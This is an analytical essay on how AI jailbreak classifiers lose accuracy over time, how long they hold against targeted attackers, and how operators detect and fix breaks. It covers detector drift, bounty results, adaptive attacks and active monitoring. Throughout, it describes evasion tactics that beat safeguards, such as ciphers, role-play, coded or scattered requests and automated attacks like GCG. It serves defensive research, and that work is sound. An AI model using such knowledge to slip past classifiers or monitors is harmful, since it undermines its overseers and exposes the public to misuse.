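The loss looks very slow or very fast depending on how one expresses it. A half-life treats the detection rate, D, as something that decays:

D(t) = D(0) × 2^(−t/H)

Here t is the time in months and H is the half-life, the time in which detection would fall by half. Detection fell from 99.8% to 94.5% in nine months, so:

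H = 9 × ln 2 / ln(99.8 / 94.5) = 9 × 0.693 / 0.0546 ≈ 114 months

That is about nine and a half years. A doubling time treats the miss rate, M, as something that grows:

M(t) = M(0) × 2^(t/T)

Misses rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, so the doubling time, T, is:

T = 9 × ln 2 / ln(5.5 / 0.2) = 9 × 0.693 / 3.31 ≈ 1.9 months

Both numbers describe the same detector over the same nine months. A defender should care more about the growth in misses, because the attacks that get through do the damage. Out of 10,000 jailbreaks, the detector would have missed 20 at the start and 550 at the end. Someone trying jailbreaks at random would have needed about 500 attempts on average to get one past it at first, and about 18 by December. A classifier that has reached its half-life misses half of all attacks, so a half-life measured in years doesn't mean the classifier can be left alone that long.

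Neither calculation shows that the change was exponential, because many different curves pass through two points. These four all start at 0.2% and reach 5.5% after nine months, but they give very different forecasts for the nine months after that:

| Assumption | Miss rate after 18 months |
|---|---|
| Detection halves every 9.5 years | 10.5% |
| Misses rise by the same number of points each month | 10.8% |
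| Misses follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve | 63% |
| Misses double every 1.9 months | Over 100%, which is impossible |

The study's averages are a reason to doubt that misses doubled steadily. If they had doubled every 1.9 months, the miss rate over the nine months would have averaged about 1.6%. A linear rise would have averaged about 2.9%. The study reported an average of 4.2% for the fixed detector, with an uncertainty of two percentage points based on ten training runs. That fits a linear rise, or an early rise that leveled off, but not steady doubling. The comparison is rough because the average and the two endpoints may come from different runs.

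The initial miss rate is also uncertain. A 28-day window contains roughly 360 jailbreaks, so a miss rate of 0.2% is less than one prompt, and 5.5% is about 20. If the detector had missed two prompts in the first window, the doubling time would be 2.7 months, though the half-life would still be about ten years. Misses clearly multiplied within nine months, but the estimated doubling time of 1.9 months is too uncertain to base a schedule on.

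### Attacks missing from the training data

Piet and colleagues also tested their detector on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks absent from their data. They generated 24 GCG strings and 32 AutoDAN strings and combined each with 50 harmful questions, for 2,800 prompts. About three quarters of these got harmful answers. The retrained detector caught only 14% of the successful GCG prompts and 10% of the successful AutoDAN prompts.

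Taking the half-life at face value, drift would need about 27 years to lower detection to 14%, while GCG attacks lowered it that far immediately. Weekly retraining had not helped because the only jailbreaks the detector had trained on were written by hand. The detector also trained on its own labels, so if GCG attacks had appeared in the traffic, it would have labeled most of them harmless and then trained on those wrong labels. A separate method that tests what a suspicious prompt does to a model caught far more of the GCG attacks.

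These attacks already existed, but they were new to the detector. GCG appeared about halfway through the period the data covers, yet a defender who collected jailbreaks only from forums would still have been almost unable to detect it in December. Which attacks a defender collects can therefore matter as much as how often they retrain the detector.

The drift figures come from a narrow set of jailbreaks. All were universal, single-turn and from 2023, and nearly all were human-written. Multi-turn and single-use jailbreaks may drift faster or slower. The people who wrote these prompts were also trying to get past ChatGPT's safety training, and the detector did not exist yet. A miss rate of 5.5% after nine months is probably optimistic for a deployed classifier that attackers can probe.

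### Newer classifiers and unfamiliar prompts

Later researchers have mostly tested classifiers on prompts from outside the training data, without tracking the classifiers over time. These tests measure how well a classifier handles unfamiliar attacks, but not how often such attacks appear.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors on the internal states of four open models, using 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. He scored them by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. AUC was above 0.99 for every model when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but fell to between 0.83 and 0.92 when he tested on a dataset he had left out of training. For Llama 3.1 8B, the chance of scoring an attack below a harmless prompt rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

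The detectors may have partly learned to recognize each dataset. A simple classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, and several of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognizing one of those datasets was enough to label the prompt correctly. Fomin doesn't claim this explains the whole gap, because removing the shortcuts he identified barely changed the results. None of the seven standard remedies he tried closed the gap.

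The same shortcut was available in JailbreaksOverTime, where nearly all the jailbreaks came from two sources and the harmless prompts came from a third. The detector's initial 99.8% may therefore also be inflated.

Guard models that companies release for others to use as safety classifiers also lose accuracy on unfamiliar prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, from Alibaba, had the best overall score, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, from IBM, fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%.

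Some of these drops are misleading. Accuracy includes correct decisions on harmless prompts, which made up 38% of the public set but only 7% of the new one. A guard model that lets nearly everything through would therefore score much better on the public set even if it caught the same share of attacks in both. Young's totals are detailed enough to calculate detection of harmful prompts separately. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell 26 points, but it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so it was equally poor at detecting both. Qwen3Guard did get worse at detecting harmful prompts, catching about 90% of them in the public set but only roughly a third in the new one.

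Even that drop has more than one possible cause. Qwen3Guard's developers may have trained it on the public prompts, but Young also wrote the new prompts differently, often as business or research questions. Some are ambiguous enough that a reasonable person might answer them.

### Thresholds drift too

A detector that never learns from jailbreaks might avoid this problem. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) describes one, called MTK. It compares a prompt with a stored set of plainly harmless and plainly harmful requests at each layer of the model, and records how the prompt's nearest neighbors change from one layer to the next. Harmless prompts tend to stay near other harmless prompts throughout, while jailbreaks tend to start near harmful requests and move toward harmless ones. MTK flags that unusual path. On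 Llama 2 7B, it detected 95% of jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 5%.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) retested MTK five months later with prompts from real users. They first set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts, using a collection of tidy, purpose-written instructions. The same threshold flagged between 12% and 27% of real users' prompts, depending on the model. When they reset it to flag about 5% of real prompts, average detection across twelve families of jailbreaks on Llama 2 fell from 96.5% to 57.0%.

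A static defense can get worse even if attackers do nothing new, because ordinary requests change as people find new uses for chatbots. A threshold that once flagged one harmless prompt in a thousand may start to flag several. Piet and colleagues mostly compared their detectors at a fixed false alarm rate, which assumes that someone keeps adjusting the threshold to maintain that rate. An operator can check for this problem fairly easily by reviewing a sample of flagged prompts, and can fix it by adjusting the threshold without retraining.

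Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that read the model's internal state. At the stricter target of 1%, none averaged more than 41.6% detection on any model. The models were small and fairly old, and the researchers had to adapt some detectors to run on them, so developers with better data may do better. But the attacks were all public, and none targeted the detectors.

Updating one of these detectors can also weaken it against other attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues expanded MTK's stored set of harmful requests with examples resembling a family of attacks it detected poorly. On Llama 3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral 7B, the same change lowered detection of the targeted family and cut the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. This effect may be specific to MTK's design, but it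 is a good reason to rerun old tests after every update.

In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) simulated streams of attacks that switched partway through to a method outside a known set. Without updates, MTK blocked 39.7% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and PromptGuard 2, a newer version of Meta's filter, blocked 30.4%. These low rates are only weak evidence that new methods are harder to detect. PromptGuard 2 flagged almost the same share of prompts (31.0%) in streams that stayed within the known set, so it was apparently weak against both known and new methods.

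### At least one filter

Xin and colleagues tested ten published attacks on seven models and six filters, using 417 harmful requests. Their results give more reason for optimism, since at least one filter caught nearly every technique.

Several of the attacks they tested are newer than some of the filters. They cite the 2023 version of Llama Guard. If that is the version they ran, it flagged 92% to 96% of the prompts from Crescendo and AdvPrompter, two attacks published in 2024 that it could not have been trained on. It flagged 58% to 66% of the prompts from a third 2024 attack and did worse on encrypted requests. Whether an older filter catches an attack seems to depend less on the attack's publication date than on whether the filter can still read the harmful request.

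However, an operator has to choose filters before knowing which attack will come. Apart from PromptGuard, which flagged harmless prompts indiscriminately, o3 was the most consistent filter. It took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per prompt, while Llama Guard took about 0.03 seconds. At a million prompts a day, o3 would cost nearly $10,000 a day.

Running o3 on a small sample of traffic would cost much less. It could not block attacks in real time, but it could help an operator notice that a cheaper filter had started to miss them.

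### What malware detectors suggest

Security researchers have studied aging in malware detectors for longer than in jailbreak detectors, and they were continuously retraining detectors on Android malware before Piet and colleagues tried it on jailbreaks. A recent study, *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), covers npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. It tested 11 detection tools with fixed settings on 6,420 malicious packages grouped by year of publication.

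One machine-learning detector caught 87% of the malicious packages from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023. By the formulas above, its half-life was about 21 months, compared with nine and a half years for the jailbreak detector. Yet its misses took about 11 months to double, compared with 1.9 months for the jailbreak detector, because it already missed 13% of packages at the start. Doubling time can be very short for a detector that starts out nearly perfect, even if it loses little accuracy, so it is a poor way to compare detectors with different starting accuracy.

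Other tools barely declined over time. One stayed above 97% in every period, but it also flagged 86% of harmless packages. A more useful one, IntelGuard, stayed above 91% from 2021 onward. It uses a language model to compare each package with written reports of earlier attacks, including experts' explanations of why the code was malicious. Guo and colleagues conclude that tools decline less if they look for what malware does instead of what its code looks like. A jailbreak defense would do the equivalent by judging the harm in a request or answer rather than the wording of the exploit.

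The detector failed even though attackers had not become more sophisticated. The share of malicious packages that used any disguise fell from 38% in the years up to 2020 to 22% in 2024–25, and the code got shorter and plainer. The detector had learned to associate malware with scrambled code, so it classified plain malware as harmless. It later partly recovered without any update, because attackers began to use a feature it already checked more often. A fixed detector's accuracy can therefore change unevenly, and can rise as well as fall.

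A jailbreak classifier could fail in the same way. If its developers trained it mainly on elaborate prompts from papers and forums, it might miss the simple claims of permission that Cisco Talos found. But the comparison is limited because npm did not scan packages before publication, so attackers had little reason to hide, and 80% of the malicious packages used no evasion. When a chatbot blocks a prompt, the attacker knows immediately that they need to try something else.

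## How long a classifier holds against attackers who target it

The fixed detector that Piet and colleagues studied went from missing almost no jailbreaks to missing 5.5% of them over nine months, but nobody was targeting it. People who target a particular classifier can break it in days, so the useful measure of durability is how many hours of expert effort or how many queries they need. In public tests since 2025, finding a universal jailbreak has taken from ten minutes to about a hundred hours, and a few systems have withstood thousands of hours of testing without one.

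### Why effort is a better measure than time

The number of days a classifier lasts depends on how many people attack it:

days to a break = hours of effort needed ÷ hours of effort per day

In two large tests that Anthropic ran, people spent very different numbers of hours per day attacking. Participants in a bounty program that Sharma and colleagues reported in January 2025 spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months, or about 80 hours a day. In Anthropic's public demo that February, people spent about 3,700 hours in one week, or roughly 530 hours a day. If a jailbreak took 3,000 hours of collective searching to find, the same classifier would last 38 days at the first rate and six at the second.

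Hours measure the skilled labor an attack takes, and queries measure how many chances the operator has to notice it. When people type their own attacks, the two rise together. Participants held about 80 chats an hour in the public demo and made about 114 attempts an hour in a later Anthropic test. A program can send thousands of queries unattended, so a defense that takes a person weeks to break may take very little labor to break with an automated attack.

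Both numbers depend on the classifier, but also on how skilled the attackers are, how much they know about the defense, what feedback they get and what counts as a break. Ratings for burglar-resistant safes have a similar limitation, since they show how many minutes a safe withstood a particular set of tools.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have the most detailed public record of targeted attacks. Sharma and colleagues started with a "constitution", written rules that sort topics into forbidden and allowed. For chemical weapons, forbidden topics include buying and purifying restricted chemicals, while allowed topics include high-school chemistry and common medications. Without the allowed list, the classifier would tend to treat chemistry in general as dangerous.

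A language model without refusal training then wrote questions and answers in every one of these categories. The researchers made more examples by translating and rewording these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks, including very long prompts and multi-turn conversations, and they added a large pool of harmless text. This let them train on many kinds of attack without waiting for each to appear in real traffic.

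They used the data to train an input classifier and an output classifier. After every token, the output classifier estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful. During training, the researchers calculated that estimate like this:

p(t) = (1 − ω) × s(t) + ω × max(s(1), …, s(t))

Here s(t) is the classifier's raw score after token t, and ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. At first every token's score counts separately, which keeps training stable. By the end, only the highest score so far counts. This matches deployment, where one score above the threshold ends the answer and the system can't take back text the user has already read.

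The input and output classifiers cover each other's weaknesses. The output classifier can stop attacks such as GCG and many-shot jailbreaking, which trick the main model but still produce recognizably harmful text. An attacker could get around it by having the model answer in code, so the researchers trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up a code.

In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, a later version of the classifiers cut the jailbreaks' success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. The test was static, though some of its prompts came from attacks designed to beat classifiers.

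### The bounty and the public demo

For the bounty, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. They offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also told participants how the defense combined its two classifiers. The estimate of 4,720 hours comes from usage logs, adjusted to match participants' own reports, and has a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

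Nobody won the top prize. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, though nine reports met that standard on more than six questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five questions.

However, this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have sold it. The hours spent attacking it are evidence that a classifier can be very hard to beat if its operator accepts a very high number of false alarms. The scoring was also easier to beat than the classifiers. Many of the best reports reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless, or used answers long enough to match the grading checklist through volume.

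One report initially looked like a universal jailbreak, but it was caused by a software fault that let users receive up to 128 more tokens, nearly a hundred words, after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues reasonably did not count it against the classifiers, but a real attacker could still have exploited it.

The public demo ran from February 3 to February 10, 2025, and had eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. It deliberately left the classifiers unchanged all week, which makes the demo the cleanest public test of a static defense against people trying to break it.

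For five days, nobody got through all eight questions. Four people did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. A second jailbreak was borderline because the attacker had to supply parts of the last answer. The successful attacks relied mostly on familiar methods, such as ciphers, role-play and harmless substitutes for sensitive words. Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, about three days before the first person got through all eight questions.

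It is tempting to conclude that the prototype was much stronger than the demo version, but the counts are too small to show that. If universal jailbreaks turn up at random, once every m hours on average, then:

P(no universal jailbreak in t hours) = e^(−t/m)

The demo had one jailbreak in 3,700 hours, so the best estimate of m, the average number of hours to a jailbreak, is 3,700. A system that weak would get through a 4,720-hour test without a jailbreak 28% of the time. Thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak is therefore also roughly what one would expect from a system that attackers can break in one week of heavy use, though the prototype was probably stronger, given how much it blocked.

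An automated grader made the demo easier than a real attack by showing participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also points out that on a live product it could have investigated users who kept setting off the classifiers, and updated the classifiers when it found a weakness. But people who want to keep using a jailbreak have no reason to report it, so a real break might last much longer than one in a contest.

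The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic asked only for a universal jailbreak, because one that worked on just some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The bounty results partly support his objection. Jailbreaks worked on the easiest question in more than 30 reports and on the hardest in only four, so how safe the system looks depends on which questions an attacker needs answered.

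Sharma and colleagues would reply that dangerous projects have many steps. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions across all reports combined. If a project had ten independent steps that each needed a detailed answer, an attacker with a 60% chance at each step would have a 0.6% chance of getting through all ten. That reasoning holds for a novice with no other source of help, but it is much less reassuring about an expert who is stuck on one step.

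### The 2026 redesign

After testers beat the original pair of classifiers with scattered and coded requests, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with the exchange classifier, which reads the prompt together with the answer as the model writes it. The model usually has to reassemble a scattered request to answer it, and the classifier can then recognize the request. The researchers needed no new training method because their existing input classifiers worked well in this role.

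The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing power than the old pair because a larger model now had to read every answer. The researchers made up for that increase in two steps. They first built the two-stage version, which adds a screening classifier about a third of the size. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

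Then they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which reads the main model's internal state. The probe multiplies each number in that state by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The a's are the internal values, the w's are their weights and b is a constant. The main model has already computed the a's, so the probe adds very little computation. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They average the scores over neighboring tokens so that one odd word doesn't cut off a harmless answer.

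In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores with nearly equal weights. The combination caught more attacks than either part alone. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, whereas two separate classifiers tended to make similar ones.

Cunningham and colleagues ran a bounty on each design. In this table, high-risk vulnerabilities worked on more than five of the eight questions, and universal jailbreaks worked on all eight:

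| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts per vulnerability | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty | Added computing cost (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 4, after 27 hours on average | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1, after 100 hours | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | None | 28 |
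| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | None | 3.5 |

The trend looks good, but most of the individual improvements are too small to be sure of. If the exchange classifier had been as weak as the original design, it would have had about a one-in-four chance of showing two or fewer vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts. A final system no better than the two-stage version would have had about an even chance of showing at most one. Pooling the three newer designs gives eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the original rate. If attempts are independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

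The classifiers also guarded four different models across the tests, counting the 2025 prototype, and the researchers changed the prizes and questions when they tested the two-stage version. The hours are even less reliable than the counts, because the comparison of 27 hours with 100 rests on only five jailbreaks and partly on the finders' own reports of their time. High-risk vulnerabilities took a mean of 33 hours to find on the two-stage version, and the only one found on the final system took 30. Neither figure is for a universal jailbreak, so they can't extend the series from 27 to 100.

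The safest conclusion is that the final system needs only about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computing power, with no sign from an estimated 1,736 hours of attack that it is weaker. The saving also matters for security, because an operator is more likely to run a defense on every request if it uses little computing power.

A footnote in the paper gives reason not to read too much into the zeros. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using substantial effort and automated tools, although the bounty had recorded none in 569,000 attempts. A larger crowd evidently doesn't make up for the absence of a few specialists with better tools, and the final system's zero comes from a bounty with about a third as many attempts.

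### Ten minutes, then seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, employs specialists of this kind. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), its team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The answers the team extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. AISI added in its summary of 2025 that biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities.

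AISI's best-known result compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement".

The improvement is real, but the "40-fold" figure compares two different tasks. On the earlier system, the expert took ten minutes to apply a jailbreak that was already public, while the team working on the later system had to invent a new one, so only the seven hours include the work of developing a jailbreak. The comparison is right for an attacker who searches the internet first, because ready-made jailbreaks had stopped working. However, the seven hours could shrink to minutes if someone published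 the new jailbreak and the developer didn't patch it.

Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of the AISI team, called time to attack a "pretty rough metric" and gave more examples of how much it varies:

| Comparison | Harder case | Easier case |
|---|---|---|
| One model, different requests | About 5 hours (biological misuse) | About 10 minutes (other harms) |
| Recent models from different developers | About 5 hours | About 30 minutes |

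The same model can thus look secure in a developer's safety document and easy to jailbreak on social media a day later. Developers have concentrated on biological weapons, and a classifier trained on biology doesn't protect against requests on other topics. Some dangerous requests also have fewer harmless uses than others, so developers can block more of them without annoying customers. Open-weight models are even easier to attack because anyone who downloads one can switch off the classifiers.

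More capable models were not much safer by default. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI and Davies both attribute the large gains to deliberate investment in defenses, which means that developers with weak safeguards could improve them without waiting for more capable models.

### Later results

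The picture since then is mixed. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Claude Fable 5 did better four months later, at least against broad attacks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), government, private and internal testers, including AISI, spent thousands of hours probing its safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. But the Amazon researchers found their narrower technique within days of the launch. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) reports that they got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to supply a way of exploiting one. Failing to find a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of testing is evidently a poor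 guide to how soon someone will find a partial one.

Some testers now measure an attacker's effort in dollars. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four frontier models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. A dollar estimate combines labor, queries and computing time in one number, which is easier to compare with an attacker's budget. It also depends on the tester's methods, so a cleverer attacker might spend less.

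Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) instead measures the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards. For chemical misuse, the figure is 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 tries on average against Google's model and 71 against OpenAI's. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are rough. A single break also gives an attacker far less than a universal jailbreak would, but an attacker can make tens of attempts in an afternoon.

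### When published defenses meet adaptive attacks

Academic defenses have mostly done worse than the best commercial ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tuned general attack methods to each defense and got success rates above 90% against most of them.

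Several kinds of defense failed. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against a protective system prompt optimized against known jailbreaks, and 100% of the time against circuit breakers, which automated Crescendo attacks had beaten about half the time. For one defense against hidden instructions, the attack success rate was 2% on a static test and 96% on an adaptive one. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't produce general resistance, something researchers had found with image classifiers years earlier.

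Four of the 12 defenses tested were filter models, the closest of the group to a safety classifier. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth. Many of the successful prompts looked so ordinary that a filter could catch them only by also flagging a lot of harmless text.

These results apply only partly to jailbreaks. Ten of the 12 defenses, including all four filters, were tested against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads on a user's behalf. A useful answer about nerve agents is harder to disguise than a hidden instruction to move a calendar entry, which can look completely innocent. After each attempt, the automated attacker also received the filter's confidence score, which a chatbot user never sees. Three of the filters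 were small models of an older type, much weaker than the classifiers Anthropic uses.

Nasr and colleagues show that a near-zero success rate for old attacks is almost useless for predicting how a defense will do against someone who targets it. Their study provides little evidence about how many hours a defense would last, because they deliberately gave their attackers large amounts of computing power. They write that they wanted to find out whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break.

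People were still better than programs at finding breaks. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. This compares one program with the best efforts from a competition that more than 500 people entered, but an operator who tests only with automated attacks will probably overestimate how long a classifier will last.

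### Is a higher cost good enough?

One can read this record as proof that defenses always fail. AISI had broken every system it tested by late 2025, specialists broke a classifier that had withstood half a million attempts in a bounty, and even Anthropic expects people to find universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 eventually. Davies says attackers have improved every time defenders have. Security researchers have good reason to take this view, since they normally assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of time.

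Developers mostly defend a more modest goal. Anthropic says it aimed to make jailbreaks of Fable 5 either narrow or very expensive, and to combine this with monitoring that would catch the successful ones. The two readings are compatible on the evidence, but they differ over whether delaying attackers without stopping them solves the problem or only postpones it.

Delay helps most against people with little skill. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts' seven hours, and many would presumably give up. Delay helps much less against a well-funded group such as a hostile government, which could easily afford the expert time. At an illustrative rate of $200 an hour, seven hours would cost $1,400, and the 100 hours for the exchange classifier's universal jailbreak would cost $20,000, the same as the top prize in Anthropic's demo.

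Sharing is a bigger problem for the argument based on attackers' effort, because once someone finds a universal jailbreak, others can copy it with almost no effort. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a rating system that takes this into account. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades a jailbreak by how easy it is to deploy, its scope and the abilities it unlocks. The number of hours it takes to find a jailbreak doesn't measure any of these.

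Attackers can also switch to a less protected model. If one developer's model takes five hours to jailbreak and another's takes 30 minutes, the stronger defense protects the public only from what the first model can do and the second can't. The first model's lead in ability doesn't last. In July 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, and users can remove any safeguards from open-weight models.

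AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society prepares for a dangerous ability before it becomes cheap and widely available. If open models catch up in about half a year, the defender's job is more manageable, because a classifier has to keep a new ability from being misused only for months.

By that standard, the claim that classifiers make attacks take more effort is the stronger of the two, but no published test comes close to showing that an unchanged classifier would last for months under attack. Anthropic's demo classifiers lasted less than a week against a few hundred people, and the best later figures are still days or weeks of one expert's work. The extra effort gives the operator more failed attempts to notice and more time to respond, but an operator who leaves the classifier unchanged uses neither.

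## Detecting and repairing a break after deployment

Skilled attackers can break an unchanged classifier within days or weeks, so a lot depends on how quickly the operator notices a break and repairs it. The exposure window runs from the first use of a working jailbreak to the deployment of a fix:

exposure window = time to detect + time to build a fix + time to test it + time to deploy it

A day saved at any stage shortens the window by a day. The last days tend to matter most, because more people use a jailbreak as it spreads. If use doubles every week, the last week of a four-week window accounts for 8 of every 15 uses, so an operator who repairs the break a week sooner prevents more than half of them.

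Detection is the hardest stage to put a time limit on, because a missed attack looks like ordinary traffic. Someone who keeps a jailbreak private may be able to use it for months. Building a fix is easier if the operator has good examples of the attack. Testing has to cover harmless prompts and older attacks as well as the new one, since Tehabsim and colleagues found that an update can make a detector worse at catching other attacks. Deployment should be quick for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but a developer can't update copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

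Detection is not always the slow part. Grok was still leaking data 78 days after Adversa AI reported its encrypted-prompt attack to xAI.

Before a fix is ready, an operator can also limit the harm by making the classifier more sensitive, suspending accounts or switching the model off. All three can affect people who have done nothing wrong.

### Active monitoring

Piet and colleagues designed a way to find jailbreaks that a classifier has missed. Their method, active monitoring, looks for a jailbreak's effect instead of its wording. If a technique is a universal jailbreak, it should work with other harmful requests too, so the monitor tries it on some. It works in three steps, after the model has answered:

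1. The monitor takes the answers that OpenAI's moderation tool rates as harmful, along with the prompts that produced them. This step requires little computing power and removes most harmless traffic.
2. A language model separates the technique from the harmful request and replaces the request with a blank. GPT-4o-mini did this correctly 95% of the time.
3. The monitor fills the blank with ten known harmful requests, one at a time, and sends each resulting prompt to a small model, Mistral 7B. If the answers cover at least five different types of harm, it reports a jailbreak.

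Each of the ten requests covers a different type of harm, such as violence or self-harm, and Mistral normally refuses all of them. Piet and colleagues counted types of harm instead of harmful answers because Mistral sometimes ignored the new request and answered the original one again. Ten answers about the same subject count as one type, so the monitor does not flag a long single-purpose prompt as a universal jailbreak.

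At a false alarm rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks in the data that had obtained a harmful answer. It caught only 81.5% of all attempts, but many of those it missed had failed against the model anyway. The regularly retrained detector caught 99.8% of these familiar jailbreaks.

Active monitoring was far better than the retrained detector at catching unfamiliar attacks. It caught 79% of the GCG prompts that got harmful answers, against the detector's 14%, and 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts, against 10%. Its accuracy also stayed constant over the ten months of data, without any training or human labels.

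Missing half the uses of a new attack is less serious for a monitor than for a filter, because the monitor has to catch the technique only once for the operator to start work on a fix. If the monitor missed 49% of successful uses of an AutoDAN prompt, and misses were independent, it would miss five in a row about 3% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, since a prompt that gets past the monitor once is likely to get past it again. The monitor is also more likely to miss a jailbreak that is used only once, because it has only one chance to catch it.

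False alarms are a bigger obstacle. A 1% rate means 10,000 alerts per million harmless prompts. Some false alarms came from harmless answers containing words like "wound" or "abuse". Others came from harmful requests that Mistral, which has fairly weak safety training, sometimes answered without any jailbreak. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using active monitoring to flag possible new threats for human analysts, not to retrain a classifier automatically. Since the second step isolates the technique, analysts could sort the alerts by technique and read one or two of each.

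Active monitoring caught three quarters of the successful jailbreaks that the retrained detector had missed. Using both raised the detection rate from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.1%. That is a small gain on familiar attacks, so the main reason to run the monitor is to catch unfamiliar ones.

Active monitoring can't protect anyone from the first use, because the user already has the answer by the time the monitor examines it.

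### Reports, records and groups of queries

Developers also rely on outsiders to find jailbreaks. In mid-2026 Anthropic opened a reporting program for Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards on HackerOne, a platform many companies use for bug bounties. It also said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

Such programs help only if someone reports the jailbreak. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, argue that monitoring and bounties work best when most people who find weaknesses mean well and use methods similar to real attackers'. They also suggest that the operator may get some warning if people try a jailbreak on mild requests, such as getting the model to swear, before using it for anything dangerous.

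Someone then has to decide which reports are urgent. Anthropic's draft severity scale has five levels, from informational to critical, and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily an attacker can use it, and how easy it is to find. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, reviewers stop scoring and classify the report as informational.

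A jailbreak's severity can therefore fall without any change to the model. One of Anthropic's examples is a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. It would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

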